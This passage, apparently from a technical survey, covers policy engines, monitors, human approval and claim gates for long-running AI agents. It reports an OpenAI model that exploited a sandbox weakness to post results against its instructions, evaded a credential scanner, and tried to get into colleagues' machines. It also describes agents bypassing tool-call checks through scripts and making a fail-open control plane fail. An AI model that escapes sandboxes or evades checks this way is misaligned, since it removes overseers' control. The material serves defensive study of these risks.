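| `transform` | Use a changed version, such as a text with names removed |

The June announcement listed only the first four and described redaction as an extra effect. The specification is still in public preview, and its details may change again.

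ACS stores nothing between calls, so the same manifest, snapshot and annotations always produce the same verdict. This makes a policy easy to test and to move between programming languages. But the harness has to supply every past fact that a rule needs. For example, if it omits an approval from step 6, the policy at step 9 will treat the action as unapproved.

By default, ACS logs contain the verdict, the policy and the time taken, but not the tool's arguments or the model's text. This keeps patients' data out of the log, but a reader who wants to know what the agent tried to do also needs the trace.

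### A policy for the join at step 9

Suppose the hospital analyst wants this rule: a join that loses more than 2% of rows stops the run until someone explains the loss. In each table one row is one patient. Before asking for a verdict on `join_tables`, the harness compares the patient numbers in the two tables and puts the counts in the snapshot. The policy could then look like this in Rego, a policy language that ACS supports:

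```
package drug_response

join := input.snapshot.join
lost := (join.patients_before - join.patients_after) / join.patients_before

verdict := {"decision": "allow"} if {
    input.tool.name != "join_tables"
} else := {"decision": "allow"} if {
    lost <= 0.02
} else := {"decision": "allow"} if {
    lost > 0.02
    join.explanation_accepted == true
} else := {"decision": "escalate", "reason": "join_loses_patients"} if {
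    lost > 0.02
} else := {"decision": "deny", "reason": "patient_counts_missing"}
```

The engine checks the conditions from top to bottom. At step 9 the counts are 1,000 and 880, a 12% loss, so the verdict is `escalate`. The harness holds the join. The analyst sees that all 120 missing patients come from one hospital and can find the lost zeros in a few minutes.

A policy that covers only permissions would check whether the agent may read the laboratory table, read the response table and run `join_tables`. The agent may do all three, so the policy would allow the incorrect join. A correct join involves the same agent, tables and tool and differs only in the data, so no rule about permissions can distinguish the two.

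The harness should set `explanation_accepted` only after the analyst has accepted an explanation for this particular join. If the agent could set it, a plausible sentence about incomplete records would be enough for the join to pass the check. NOMOS likewise accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's own claims.

The policy counts patients rather than rows because a faulty join can drop 120 patients, duplicate the rows of 120 others and still return 1,000 rows. Five joins that each lose 1.9% of the patients would all pass but together lose about 9%, so the harness should always compare the count with the original 1,000.

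In the original run, the agent wrote its own Python code for the join, and a harness can't easily count the patients in advance from code alone. The check then has to move to `post_tool_call`, after the code has run but before the agent gets the result. This is acceptable because a join does no harm by itself, as long as the harness also removes any faulty table the code has saved.

### Policy engines and rule languages for agents

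Open Policy Agent (OPA), which runs policies written in Rego, and Cedar are general policy engines that organisations use to decide, from structured facts, whether someone may do something. Microsoft argues for ACS on the grounds that these engines have no concept of an agent's loop, so they don't determine when to request a decision, which facts to collect or how to apply the decision. ACS supplements the engines, calling OPA or Cedar to evaluate the rules.

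ACS also fills only part of the gap, because it defines the points and the format but leaves the harness to collect the facts and carry out the verdict. A developer could run the hospital policy in OPA without ACS by writing the call by hand. ACS mainly saves developers from rewriting that code for every agent framework, which matters more to a large company than to one research group. Microsoft's announcement and documentation report no tests of how many harmful actions a policy under ACS would stop.

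*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for writing rules, each with a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In one example, a bank transfer triggers the rule, the check is whether the recipient is outside the family, and if so, the enforcement is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a predefined action or tell the model to reconsider.

They tested it on an agent instructed to run 25 kinds of risky code. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 (79%). In two of the categories, the programs turned out not to contain the fault in question. Leaving those out raises the figure to 91%, which fits the paper's claim of more than 90%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 harmless, and let them run. If the system had blocked programs without asking anyone, about 17% of its blocks would have been mistakes.

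In a simulated household, AgentSpec's rules stopped every hazardous task, such as pouring water on a laptop, across ten categories. The share of safe tasks the agent completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. But the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks they then tested, so the rules would probably stop a smaller share of hazards the researchers hadn't seen.

Blocking can interfere with ordinary tasks much more than that. Yu and colleagues also tested their rules on AgentDojo, which hides an attacker's instructions in material the agent reads. On its banking tasks, the rules stopped every transfer to the attacker, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 79% to 71%. On a set of workplace chat tasks, broadening one rule cut successful attacks from 15 in 105 to none, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 57% to 14%.

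Checking an action against fixed rules adds very little delay. AgentSpec took about 3 milliseconds to check a piece of code. *AgentWall* (2026) reports an average of 0.2 milliseconds, and Microsoft claims less than 0.1 milliseconds for 99% of its toolkit's decisions. A judge model is far slower. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) measured an average of 15.3 seconds per check by a model, compared with 0.44 milliseconds for a formal verifier. With one check per step, the model would add about ten minutes to a 40-step run. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) reports only 150 to 500 milliseconds for checks by a model, so the delay depends heavily on the model and the question.

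Reliably recording an action can take longer than deciding whether to allow it. *CATP* added about 85 milliseconds to each call in Claude Code and Codex, which includes loading the policy, storing the action and writing a tamper-evident log entry to disk. This adds about 3.4 seconds over 40 calls, which hardly matters in a run that lasts half an hour.

### Actions that bypass the check

A check on tool calls covers what the agent asks a tool to do, but not everything that happens once the tool is running. For example, an agent forbidden to commit untested code can write a script that makes the commit, then make a harmless-looking request to run it.

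Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, instead enforce rules in the operating system's kernel, where any program that the agent's tools start is visible. To compare methods, they took 38 rules from real software projects and prepared five partial runs for each. Two runs obeyed the rule and three broke it, one each through a direct tool call, a script and a file that looked harmless. An agent then continued each run and received any refusals.

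| Method | Where it checks | Violations detected and corrected (of 114) | Compliant runs wrongly disrupted (of 76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | Tool calls | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns | Tool calls | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES, which labels data and follows the labels | Tool calls | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | Operating system | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | Operating system | 86 | 18 |

The methods that check tool calls did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations but caught almost none of the indirect ones. The researchers made two-thirds of the violations indirect, so the overall totals favour their own system. The table is better evidence that tool-call checks miss indirect violations than of how often agents commit them.

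The two ActPlane rows differ only in whether the agent received a reason for the refusal. Both versions detected about three-quarters of the violations. The agent complied in 98% of detected cases when it got a reason, compared with 31% when it got only a general error. Explanations also raised the number of wrongly disrupted runs from 1 to 18. The paper attributes these disruptions to rules that were too broad, but both versions had the same rules. Perhaps an agent is more likely to act on a mistaken refusal when it comes with a reason.

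ActPlane slowed a replay of agent work by 1.9% with 32 rules loaded. But it doesn't inspect file contents, so it could stop the hospital agent from opening a table but couldn't detect that 120 patients were missing from it.

Developers sometimes leave a way for tool calls to bypass a check in their own product. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) tried to time each check in a working product but got no readings for the approval check during scripted procedures. Tool calls in those procedures never went through the check, because the product asked for approval only in another mode. Counting how many tool calls have a matching verdict in the log would reveal such a gap in any system.

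A check can also miss an action because agents report the same kind of action under different tool names. In *CATP*'s tests, Claude Code reported a file edit as a call to a tool named `Write`, while Codex made the edit through its command line and reported it as `Bash`. A rule that covers only `Write` would therefore catch Claude Code's edit but miss Codex's.

### Rules that are wrong or conflict

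A policy engine enforces whatever rules it is given, including faulty ones. Yu and colleagues had a language model turn written policies into rules and then checked the rules mechanically. Of the candidate rules, 29 of 79 for the airline (37%) and 7 of 53 for the shop (13%) couldn't work as written. One clause required the agent to authenticate the customer before doing anything else. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have got past its first step.

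A program can find this kind of fault by comparing each rule with the list of tools, but it won't find a rule that runs but has the wrong meaning this way. In a test on a telephone company's policy, the instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment became a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying runs in which the agent had succeeded without any rules. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in those runs. The hospital analyst could test the 2% limit in the same way on earlier studies, if their traces contain the patient counts.

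Rules that are each sensible alone can also deadlock an agent when combined. Suppose one hospital rule stops all work until the analyst accepts an explanation for the lost patients, and another forbids messages to the analyst until the join is complete. The agent can then neither finish the join nor ask about it. NOMOS checks for rules that place contradictory requirements on the same tool, but its deadlock check examines one rule at a time and would miss this deadlock.

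When two rules conflict, the engine needs an order of precedence. Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a guide to using Microsoft's toolkit in another agent framework, puts denials first, then rules that give the agent guidance, then permissions, and denies anything that no rule covers. This order is cautious, but a separate permission can't override a denial, so policy writers have to put any exception in the denial itself. Even a short policy can behave in ways its writers didn't expect. In one of AgentWall's own tests, the developers expected the system to ask the user before deleting a temporary folder, but it refused outright.

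Writing good rules takes a lot of work. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a review of the policies for 24 places where an agent's tool calls take effect. The first pass found 18 problems, half of them serious, including missing limits on where data could go and approvals given in free text. The policies covered 149 separate fields and needed 141 tests.

### Facts that are missing or out of date

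A correct rule can give the wrong verdict if its facts are out of date. Suppose the harness counts the patients, but another program replaces the response table before the join runs, so the verdict is based on a table that no longer exists. The harness can prevent this by running the count and the join on the same fixed copy, or by checking just before the join that each table's hash still matches its hash at the time of the count.

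Approvals also go out of date. In NOMOS, an approval covers one attempt, so if a booking fails, the agent has to ask the customer again before retrying. This can be annoying, but otherwise an agent could use one "yes" for a series of requests that drift from what the customer agreed to. The harness should also store approvals outside the conversation, since compaction can erase them just as it erases rules.

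The wording of a rule determines what happens when a fact is missing. If there are no counts, "Deny the join if the counts show a loss above 2%" lets the join through, while "Allow the join only if the counts show a loss of 2% or less" blocks it. The hospital policy takes the second form, so it ends with a denial.

### When the control plane is down

If the policy engine crashes or doesn't answer, the harness can block the action (failing closed) or let it through (failing open). ACS fails closed by returning `deny` after any internal error, but if the connection breaks, the harness never receives that answer and must be set to deny the action itself. In the Strands Agents guide, the developer can choose to raise an error (the default), let the action proceed or deny it.

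Failing closed makes long runs fragile. If the engine fails to answer one call in 1,000, independently each time, and the harness never retries, about 10% of runs with 100 calls will hit at least one failure. Retrying handles most of these failures, and a run with a checkpoint can pause until a longer outage ends. The harness should also tell the agent that the refusal came from a system fault. Otherwise the agent may treat it as an obstacle and look for a way around it.

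A control plane that fails open lets actions proceed unchecked when it is down. This keeps the run going, but it also lets an agent disable the check by making the control plane fail. The agents in OpenAI's July evaluation overloaded a shared service until it failed. If that service had been such a control plane, every later action would have gone unchecked.

The choice can differ from one action to another. If the control plane is down, the hospital agent could keep reading published papers, because a mistake there would do little harm. It should not send an email, use up a blood sample or replace a table until the checks are working again.

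### Independent or built into the harness

Forrester treats governing agents as a separate problem from building them and from fitting them into a company's work, although many vendors sell products for more than one of the three. The strongest reason to keep governance separate is that neither the agent nor whoever builds it can then quietly weaken the rules. Separation also lets a security team keep the same rules when the company changes frameworks, and find all the records in one place.

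However, an outside system often lacks the information needed to apply the rule. Zheng and colleagues examined the instruction files of 64 software projects and found 1,127 rules whose violation a computer system could detect. Only 26% of these rules contained everything needed to enforce them. Another 64% depended on knowledge of the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite", and the rest depended on the current task. The hospital rule has the same problem, because a general control plane wouldn't include the requirement that the join keep every patient.

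In ActPlane, people or programs with more authority than the agent load rules before it starts. The agent can add stricter rules but can't remove or relax any it has inherited. In the hospital study, the analyst would set the 2% limit, and the agent could add a rule that one particular table must contain all 1,000 patients. The limit would apply even if the agent never added its rule.

ACS is only partly independent. The rules and the decision can be outside the agent's framework, but the harness collects the facts and enforces the verdict, so a bug in the harness can make even a correct policy fail. This is probably good enough for the join, because someone can repair the table and rerun the analysis. For the blood sample, the laboratory's own ordering system should refuse any request without a valid approval, whatever the harness has done.

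## Live monitors and human review

The hospital's rule about lost patients works only because the analyst foresaw that kind of mistake. Nobody has written rules for most faults in a long agent run, so live monitors and the people who answer their alarms have to find those faults.

### What a monitor reads and when it acts

Monitors use different kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it could reveal about the join at step 9 | Main weakness |
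|---|---|---|
| Single actions | The code keeps only patients who appear in both tables | Misses harm that builds up over several harmless-looking steps |
| Sequences of actions | The study had 1,000 patients at step 8 and 880 at step 10 | Long histories are slow and expensive to read |
| Stated reasoning | The agent expected every patient to match | The agent may leave out what matters |
| Resource use | Nothing, since the join took a normal amount of time | Wrong results often cost as much as right ones |

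Resource use is a more helpful signal when an agent is repeating steps without making progress. A monitor can compare the agent's use with what successful runs usually need. Asking the agent whether it will finish works less well. *BAGEN* (2026) had models estimate during a task whether they could still complete it within their budget. In runs that eventually failed, the models still answered "feasible" more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their estimates dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when stopping would have saved little.

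A monitor that checks an action before the agent takes it can prevent harm, but the agent has to wait for it. One that runs alongside the agent causes no delay, but its alarm may come a few steps late. That would mean redoing a few steps in the case of the join, but it would be too late for an email or a blood sample. A monitor that reads the run only after it ends can still stop people from relying on the result.

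### Why most alarms can be false

Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and recall is the share of faults that the monitor catches. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high:

```
precision = real alarms / all alarms
recall    = faults caught / all faults
F1        = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Suppose a 200-step run has 2 faulty steps and 198 sound ones. A monitor that catches 90% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound steps will raise, on average, 1.8 real alarms and 9.9 false ones, so its precision is only about 15%. Precision is low even though the monitor is fairly accurate on any single step, because sound steps outnumber faulty ones 99 to 1.

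An operator can reduce the false alarms in several ways, each with a cost. The figures below are averages per run, and the rates for the higher threshold are invented:

| Change | Alarms | Real alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 1.8 | 15% | 90% | 0.26 |
| Higher threshold, which catches 60% of faults and flags 1% of sound steps | 3.2 | 1.2 | 38% | 60% | 0.46 |
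| Independent second check of each alarm, with the original monitor's error rates | 2.1 | 1.6 | 77% | 81% | 0.79 |
| One alarm per block of ten steps, if any step in it looks faulty | 9.1 | 1.9 | 21% | 94% | 0.34 |
| One judgment on each block as a whole, with the original error rates | 2.7 | 1.8 | 67% | 90% | 0.77 |

The higher threshold misses 40% of the faults instead of 10%. The second check looks best in the table, but its figures assume that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. Two language models that read the same trace may well make the same mistakes. If the second monitor wrongly confirmed half of the false alarms, precision would be about 25%.

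For blocks, the table counts those that contain a fault, assuming the two faults fall in different blocks. Merging the flags within a block helps only a little, because a block of ten sound steps still has a 40% chance of containing at least one false flag. Judging the block as a whole helps much more if the monitor is as accurate on ten steps as on one, but that would need to be tested. Either way, the alarm no longer identifies the faulty step, and it may come as many as nine steps later.

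Precision also depends on how common errors are. In the terminal runs that Rahman and colleagues labelled, about 11% of steps were wrong, and the same monitor would have a precision of about 69% on those runs. A developer who tests a monitor on runs full of errors will therefore measure a much higher precision than an operator whose agent rarely makes them.

### Warning that a run is going to fail

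Some monitors predict whether the whole run will fail instead of judging each step. Their training data is easier to collect because each past run only has to be labeled with how it ended. *PrefixGuard* (2026) trains a monitor this way and applies it to the part of the run completed so far. The monitor predicts failure within a chosen horizon, such as the next three steps. A longer horizon gives earlier warnings but doesn't always catch more failures.

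PrefixGuard beat every baseline in all 24 comparisons. Its average lead, which measures how far before the end of a run the warning came, was 0.15 to 0.39 on the four benchmarks. The baselines' leads were 0.03 to 0.12, so their warnings came just before the run ended.

The study also tested a general language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as a judge with no special training. Its score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect monitor. The judge scored 0.45, 0.40, 0.08 and 0.11 on the four benchmarks, no better than a simple statistical method, and it needed a model call for every step. A capable model is therefore not necessarily a good monitor without training.

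In *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026), a predictor estimates the probability of failure at each turn, and a separate stopping rule decides whether to alert now or wait for more evidence. The operator can adjust the balance between accurate and early alerts without retraining the predictor. A hospital might choose early, less certain warnings for an agent run that is about to use up samples, and later, more certain ones for a run that only reads papers.

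The drawback of learning only from outcomes is that the early steps of a failed run may have been sound. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) handles this by finding the first critical error that the agent never corrected. It treats the steps before that error as sound and those after it as on the way to failure. The monitor uses only what an outside observer can see, whereas some other methods use the model's confidence in each word it writes, which an operator may not have for a commercial model.

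Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues found that scoring each step separately also tends to place a failure at a later step than the one where it occurred. In a live run, that delay gives the error time to spread.

*AgentForesight* (2026) reports that its 7-billion-parameter auditor raised a false alarm in only 4 of 169 sound runs (2.4%). In one of those four, a verifying agent wrote that an answer was wrong because 13 was not 11, then caught its mistake in the next step and confirmed 11. The auditor mistook this temporary error for a lasting one. In a failed run, the auditor correctly blamed the managing agent but flagged the point where the agent committed to an unverified "yes" instead of the earlier step where the agent first wrote that answer.

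Even a low false-alarm rate of 2.4% can produce more false alarms than real ones when failures are rare. Suppose 1% of an operator's runs fail and the auditor catches every failure. In 1,000 runs, it would raise 10 real alarms and about 23 false ones, a precision of 30%.

### Correcting errors during the run

An alarm can also start a repair without waiting for a person. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive Self-Correction for Multi-Agent System via Prototype-Guided Next-Execution Reconstruction*, describe a system called MASC that does this for groups of agents:

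1. A small model turns the task, the agents' roles and their earlier messages into lists of numbers called embeddings.
2. A language model uses these to predict the embedding of the next step.
3. When the real step arrives, MASC measures how far it is from the prediction. It also measures how far the prediction is from a prototype, which represents a typical sound step and helps early in a run, when there is little history.
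4. If the combined score passes a threshold, a separate correction agent rewrites the step before the other agents read it.

Without access to the right answers, MASC had an AUC-ROC of 78% on one set of Who&When runs and 76% on the other. AUC-ROC is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty step gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing would score 50%. MASC identified the exact faulty step in only 21% to 22% of runs.

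AUC-ROC doesn't give a monitor's false-alarm rate or account for how rare faults are. A monitor with an AUC-ROC of 78% that flagged 5% of sound steps would catch about 29% of faults, compared with 90% in the example above. This rough estimate assumes that the scores of sound and faulty steps follow bell curves of equal width.

With MASC added, four kinds of agent group did better on six sets of questions and short programming tasks, by an average of about 1.3 percentage points. That is a small gain, and these tasks are much shorter than a research run. A comparison on school mathematics problems shows why the detector matters:

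| Detector that triggers the correction | Average accuracy | Change from no correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | – |
| MASC | 89.6% | +2.5 |
| Classifier built on BERT, a small language model | 87.6% | +0.5 |
| Classifier built on a larger language model | 86.3% | −0.9 |
| Judge model that reads step by step | 86.2% | −0.9 |

Agents did worse with two of the detectors than with no correction, probably because false alarms made the correction agent rewrite steps that were already right. A false alarm does little harm if an operator ignores it, but an automatic repair may turn it into a new error.

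### Predicting the health of a group of agents

*ADE-PRF* (Liu, July 2026) describes a framework that tries to predict trouble in a running group of agents by forecasting a score, called the Trust Margin, eight hours ahead. The score ranges from 0 to 100 and combines 20 signals, including whether processes are alive, whether tool calls succeed and how often checks between agents pass. The framework never reads the content of the agents' output, because Liu considers language models too unreliable to judge other models.

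The company behind the framework ran it for 15 days on six sets of agents. Liu then checked past forecasts against what happened, using several alert thresholds:

| Alert threshold | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 48% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 64% | 32% | 0.43 |
| 3 | 68% | 21% | 0.32 |
| 5 | 74% | 9% | 0.15 |

A system that raised an alarm every time would have had an F1 of 0.69, higher than any in the table. Real declines made up 10,266 of the 19,458 cases, so its precision would have been 53% and its recall 100%. Liu also warns that testing on past data may overstate how well the alerts work on new data.

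The best forecasting method was barely more accurate than assuming that the score would stay the same, with average errors of 1.228 and 1.229 points respectively. The method predicted a decline every time, so the 76.8% accuracy that Liu emphasises for the direction of change is the share of cases in which the score declined.

The score looks more useful for detecting trouble that has already begun. When a shared server ran short of memory, the framework detected a decline across several agents after about 16 minutes. Staff took 47 minutes, though the comparison is slightly unfair because their time includes diagnosing the problem. A later version, which monitors individual signals, gave warnings in all 18 staged scenarios, but Liu hasn't yet measured its false alarms over months of use.

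The framework would have missed the hospital join, because it doesn't read the number of patients.

### OpenAI's monitor for long runs

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reads whole sequences of actions. The company built it after limited internal use of a model that can work on one problem for a very long time. Earlier models usually gave up when they hit a restriction, but this one kept trying. For one task, its instructions were to post the results only on OpenAI's internal Slack, but the public benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could submit the results there.

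In another task, the model got around a scanner meant to block the use of a credential. Its reasoning and its comments to the user both described what it was doing. OpenAI concluded that checking each action separately can allow every step of a sequence whose outcome nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on these incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs. The new monitor checks the run for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety limit. It can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and lets the work continue if the alarm was false. Reviewing a specific event is easier for the user than watching a run for days.

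To test the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new system caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that those it missed were all low severity. In one miss, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried to get into some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop. The command had no effect only because it timed out, so the low-severity rating fits the outcome better than the harm the command could have caused.

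OpenAI then restored limited internal access. As of 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, since staff can report only what they notice, and that same day the company linked agents from a separate evaluation to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had deliberately made the first version of the monitor cautious and has since been tuning it to interrupt users less. It published no figures for precision, recall or the number of interruptions, so outsiders can't tell how many more faults the monitor misses because of the tuning.

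### What to send to a person

An alarm is useful only if someone responds to it well, and the agents in the episode records by Wang and colleagues never fully did. A person with time and knowledge of the study might respond better, but can't examine every step.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, suggests sorting actions by risk, so that low-risk actions go ahead, risky ones need approval, and some are never allowed. It also suggests that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start, which could prevent many later questions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) summarises Microsoft's response to a US government consultation, in which the company similarly argues that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person.

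In the hospital study, the agent could read papers and draw charts without asking. A join that loses 12% of patients might be wrong, so the analyst should review it. A person should always decide whether to use the last of a blood sample, even if no monitor flags a problem, because using it up can't be undone.

The reviewer also needs more choices than approving or rejecting an action. Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers both simple confirmation and "return of control", which lets the person change the details of an action or add information before it runs. The hospital analyst could use return of control to restore the missing zeros in the patient numbers. If the analyst just refused the join, the agent would have to guess what was wrong.

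A reviewer needs to see what an action will do to decide well whether to approve it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. The reports show how review can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does because all 290 involve damage.

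A useful prompt for the join would show the analyst that it keeps 880 of 1,000 patients, that all 120 missing patients come from one hospital, and that both original tables will remain intact. "Run `join.py`?" alone would be almost useless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, suggests that prompts should show whether the user can undo an action, which is why the prompt mentions the original tables. The study also notes that an agent can stay within its permissions and still go beyond its task, so the prompt should explain how the action serves the user's request.

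### Approval fatigue

People who approve many requests may stop reading them. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were in a hurry. In their responses to the consultation, Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell agents, name approval fatigue as a core weakness.

The best measurements come from *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), which followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. Between their earliest and latest reviews, the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Reviews also took about 3.5 times as long to finish, but this includes time in the queue, so it doesn't show that people read more carefully.

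The study gives some reasons to doubt that the approval rate rose because agents improved. The rate tracked each reviewer's experience more closely than the date, the typical size of the changes stayed the same, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. Still, reviewers may have learned which parts of an agent's code they could safely skim. The study didn't measure how many of the approved changes were faulty, so it can't show whether reviewers were careless or had good reason to trust the agents.

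If reviewers tire, sending them more requests can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) draws this conclusion from a model of a reviewer whose attention runs down, not from a study of real people. The 200-step run with two faults can illustrate the argument with invented numbers. Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of the faults they review, minus 0.4 percentage points for every request in the run.

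| What the reviewer sees | Requests | Share of those faults caught | Faults caught, of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 200 | 15% | 0.3 |
| Only the monitor's alarms | About 12 | 90% | 1.6 |

Reviewing only 6% of the steps catches five times as many faults as reviewing every step, even though the monitor misses some. But if each request reduced the reviewer's attention by only 0.02 points, reviewing every step would catch slightly more faults (1.8 instead of 1.7). The right number of requests therefore depends on how quickly reviewers tire.

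Such measurements are scarce. *Habituation at the Gate* measures approvals and waiting times but not errors caught, and it covers finished code rather than actions awaiting permission. *From Delegation to Action Approval* hypothesizes that developers review less closely as requests accumulate, but leaves this for others to test. The evidence does not yet support recommending, say, 10 requests an hour instead of 50.

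The lack of data also makes it risky to let a system learn permissions from past approvals. If the hospital analyst approved 50 joins without reading them, the system might stop requiring approval for joins.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking how often reviewers disagree with the agent, rotating them between tasks, and having them regularly do the underlying work without AI. It also recommends choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approving the result. In the hospital study, a researcher who hopes to publish the 4-point lead would be a poor choice of reviewer.

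A falling rate of disagreement could mean that the agent has improved or that the reviewer is tired. An operator could distinguish the two by planting known faults among the requests and counting how many the reviewer catches. The harness would have to block the planted actions even if the reviewer approved them.

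## Deciding which results may be claimed

Even if monitors and reviewers allow every step of the hospital run, a person or a system still has to decide whether the report may say that the new predictor is 4 points better. Designers of research agents have put gates on the plan, on each experiment and on each written claim.

| Place of the gate | What it can examine | What it could do in the hospital run | What it can't see |
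|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The intended steps | Require a patient count after every join | The data, including the missing zeros |
| Experiment | The code and output of one piece of work | Reject a joined table with 880 patients | How the report will describe the result |
| Claim | A sentence and the evidence offered for it | Hold back "4 points better on 1,000 patients" | Errors that leave no sign in that evidence |

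### Approving the plan

cmbagent is a system of about 30 agents, built mainly for cosmology, that works without human help. Xu, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Planning & Control System with Language Agents for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, describe how it makes a plan. A planner agent proposes a list of steps, each with a sub-task, instructions and the name of the agent that will do it. A reviewer agent criticises the list and the planner revises it, for as many rounds as the user has chosen. A controller then hands out the steps one at a time, either to an engineer agent that writes code or to a researcher agent that interprets results.

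The reviewer's role is mostly advisory. In the system's flow chart, the plan counts as approved after the last round, so one with a serious fault could still go ahead.

On 50 short data-handling problems, cmbagent solved 39 with planning and control and 33 in a simpler mode that makes a single attempt. Three of the six extra solutions came from one group of ten problems. The planning and control mode adds planning, review and step-by-step control all at once, so the comparison can't show whether the reviewer helped.

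A plan that looks sensible can also allow the hospital agent's mistake. In cmbagent's final plan for analyzing supernova data, the engineer must remove missing values and check for outliers, but doesn't have to report how many supernovae remain. Suppose the hospital plan had the same instruction, and the join at step 9 kept all 1,000 patients but left blanks where it found no match. The cleaning at step 12 would then delete the same 120 patients, as the plan instructed. A reviewer could prevent this by requiring a count after each step, but would have to think of it in advance.

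### Checking each experiment

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FARS*, describe a system that writes whole machine-learning papers and checks the work one experiment at a time. Its planning agent turns a research proposal into an ordered list of items: preparing the software, running baselines, running the main experiments, deciding whether the results justify going on, and further analysis. A program checks the list's format, required fields, categories and order. Each item then goes through the same loop:

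1. An agent writes a detailed plan for the item.
2. A separate review agent compares this plan with the proposal, and the first agent revises it until the reviewer approves.
3. The first agent carries out the plan.
4. The agent assesses its own result, and the harness checks that the required outputs are complete.
5. The harness commits the outputs to version control and starts the next item.

This addresses two habits of agents on long tasks: rushing through everything at once, and declaring success after a shallow attempt. Because the harness holds the list, an agent can't drop or add items unnoticed. But a complete output may still be wrong. The hospital agent's joined table would pass the check at stage 4 unless the item specified how many patients the table should contain.

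FARS also checks claims. Before drafting starts, an analysis agent links each central claim to the experiments and files behind it. The system later compares the numbers in the paper with those files.

In its first public deployment, FARS produced 166 papers in 417 hours, at about $1,120 each. Volunteer experts with access to the code, logs and raw outputs then wrote 282 reviews of 140 of the papers. They flagged integrity problems in 39 of these papers (28%). A language model classified 16 of the flagged reviews as describing fabricated results and 20 as describing invented methods or baselines.

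These problems got past every check in the system. Nobody ran FARS without the checks, so the figures don't show how many other problems the checks prevented. Tang and colleagues write that the reviewers "reliably caught" the most serious problems, but nobody planted errors to find out how many the reviewers missed.

The reviewers' most common complaint was about the experiments, which they criticised in 93% of reviews, most often for using too few datasets or for results that might not hold in other settings. The average rating was 3.2 out of 10, where 6 is the threshold for acceptance. A gate that checks whether an agent has finished the planned experiments can't make up for a plan with too few of them. In 18% of all reviews, the reviewers also said that the paper's claims went further than its results justified.

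### ResearchLoop's ledger of claims

Xia and Wang (2026), in *RESEARCHLOOP*, put the main gate at the point where a sentence enters the paper. In their system, a finished run or a passed test doesn't by itself entitle anyone to state a result. The system keeps five main kinds of record:

- The research question says what the project is trying to find out and what would count against the hypothesis. It divides into smaller questions, and every task must belong to one of them.
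- A task contract names the question a task serves, the files the worker may touch, the outputs it must produce and the claims it may not make.
- An evidence object is a stored item such as a log, a run report or a file's hash.
- The claim ledger lists every candidate claim with its question, the evidence it needs, its scope and its status.
- A gate lists the evidence that a class of claim needs and says how to check it.

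The class of a claim determines how much evidence it needs. Researchers need only a system's specification and a ledger entry to claim that it records file hashes, but they need controlled runs, fixed baselines and measurements chosen in advance to claim that hashes make research easier to reproduce.

For each task, the system works as follows:

1. It rejects the task if the contract doesn't name a research question, a class of claim, the evidence required and the permitted scope.
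2. The worker, which may be an agent, a script or a person, carries out the task.
3. The system adds the outputs and the worker's report to the evidence.
4. If the work failed or a required output is missing, the system records a "blocker", and the claims that depend on the task stay out of the paper.
5. Otherwise it applies the gate to each claim linked to the task. It admits the claim within its stated scope if the gate passes, and marks it contradicted if the evidence goes against it. In any other case the claim stays blocked or in draft, with a note of what is missing.
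6. It updates the ledger. Once every gate in the current version of the project has an outcome, it produces a closing report, from which the next version starts.

The procedure has a gap at stage 5. The published gate format has a condition for passing but none for contradiction, so it isn't clear how a gate would detect evidence against a claim.

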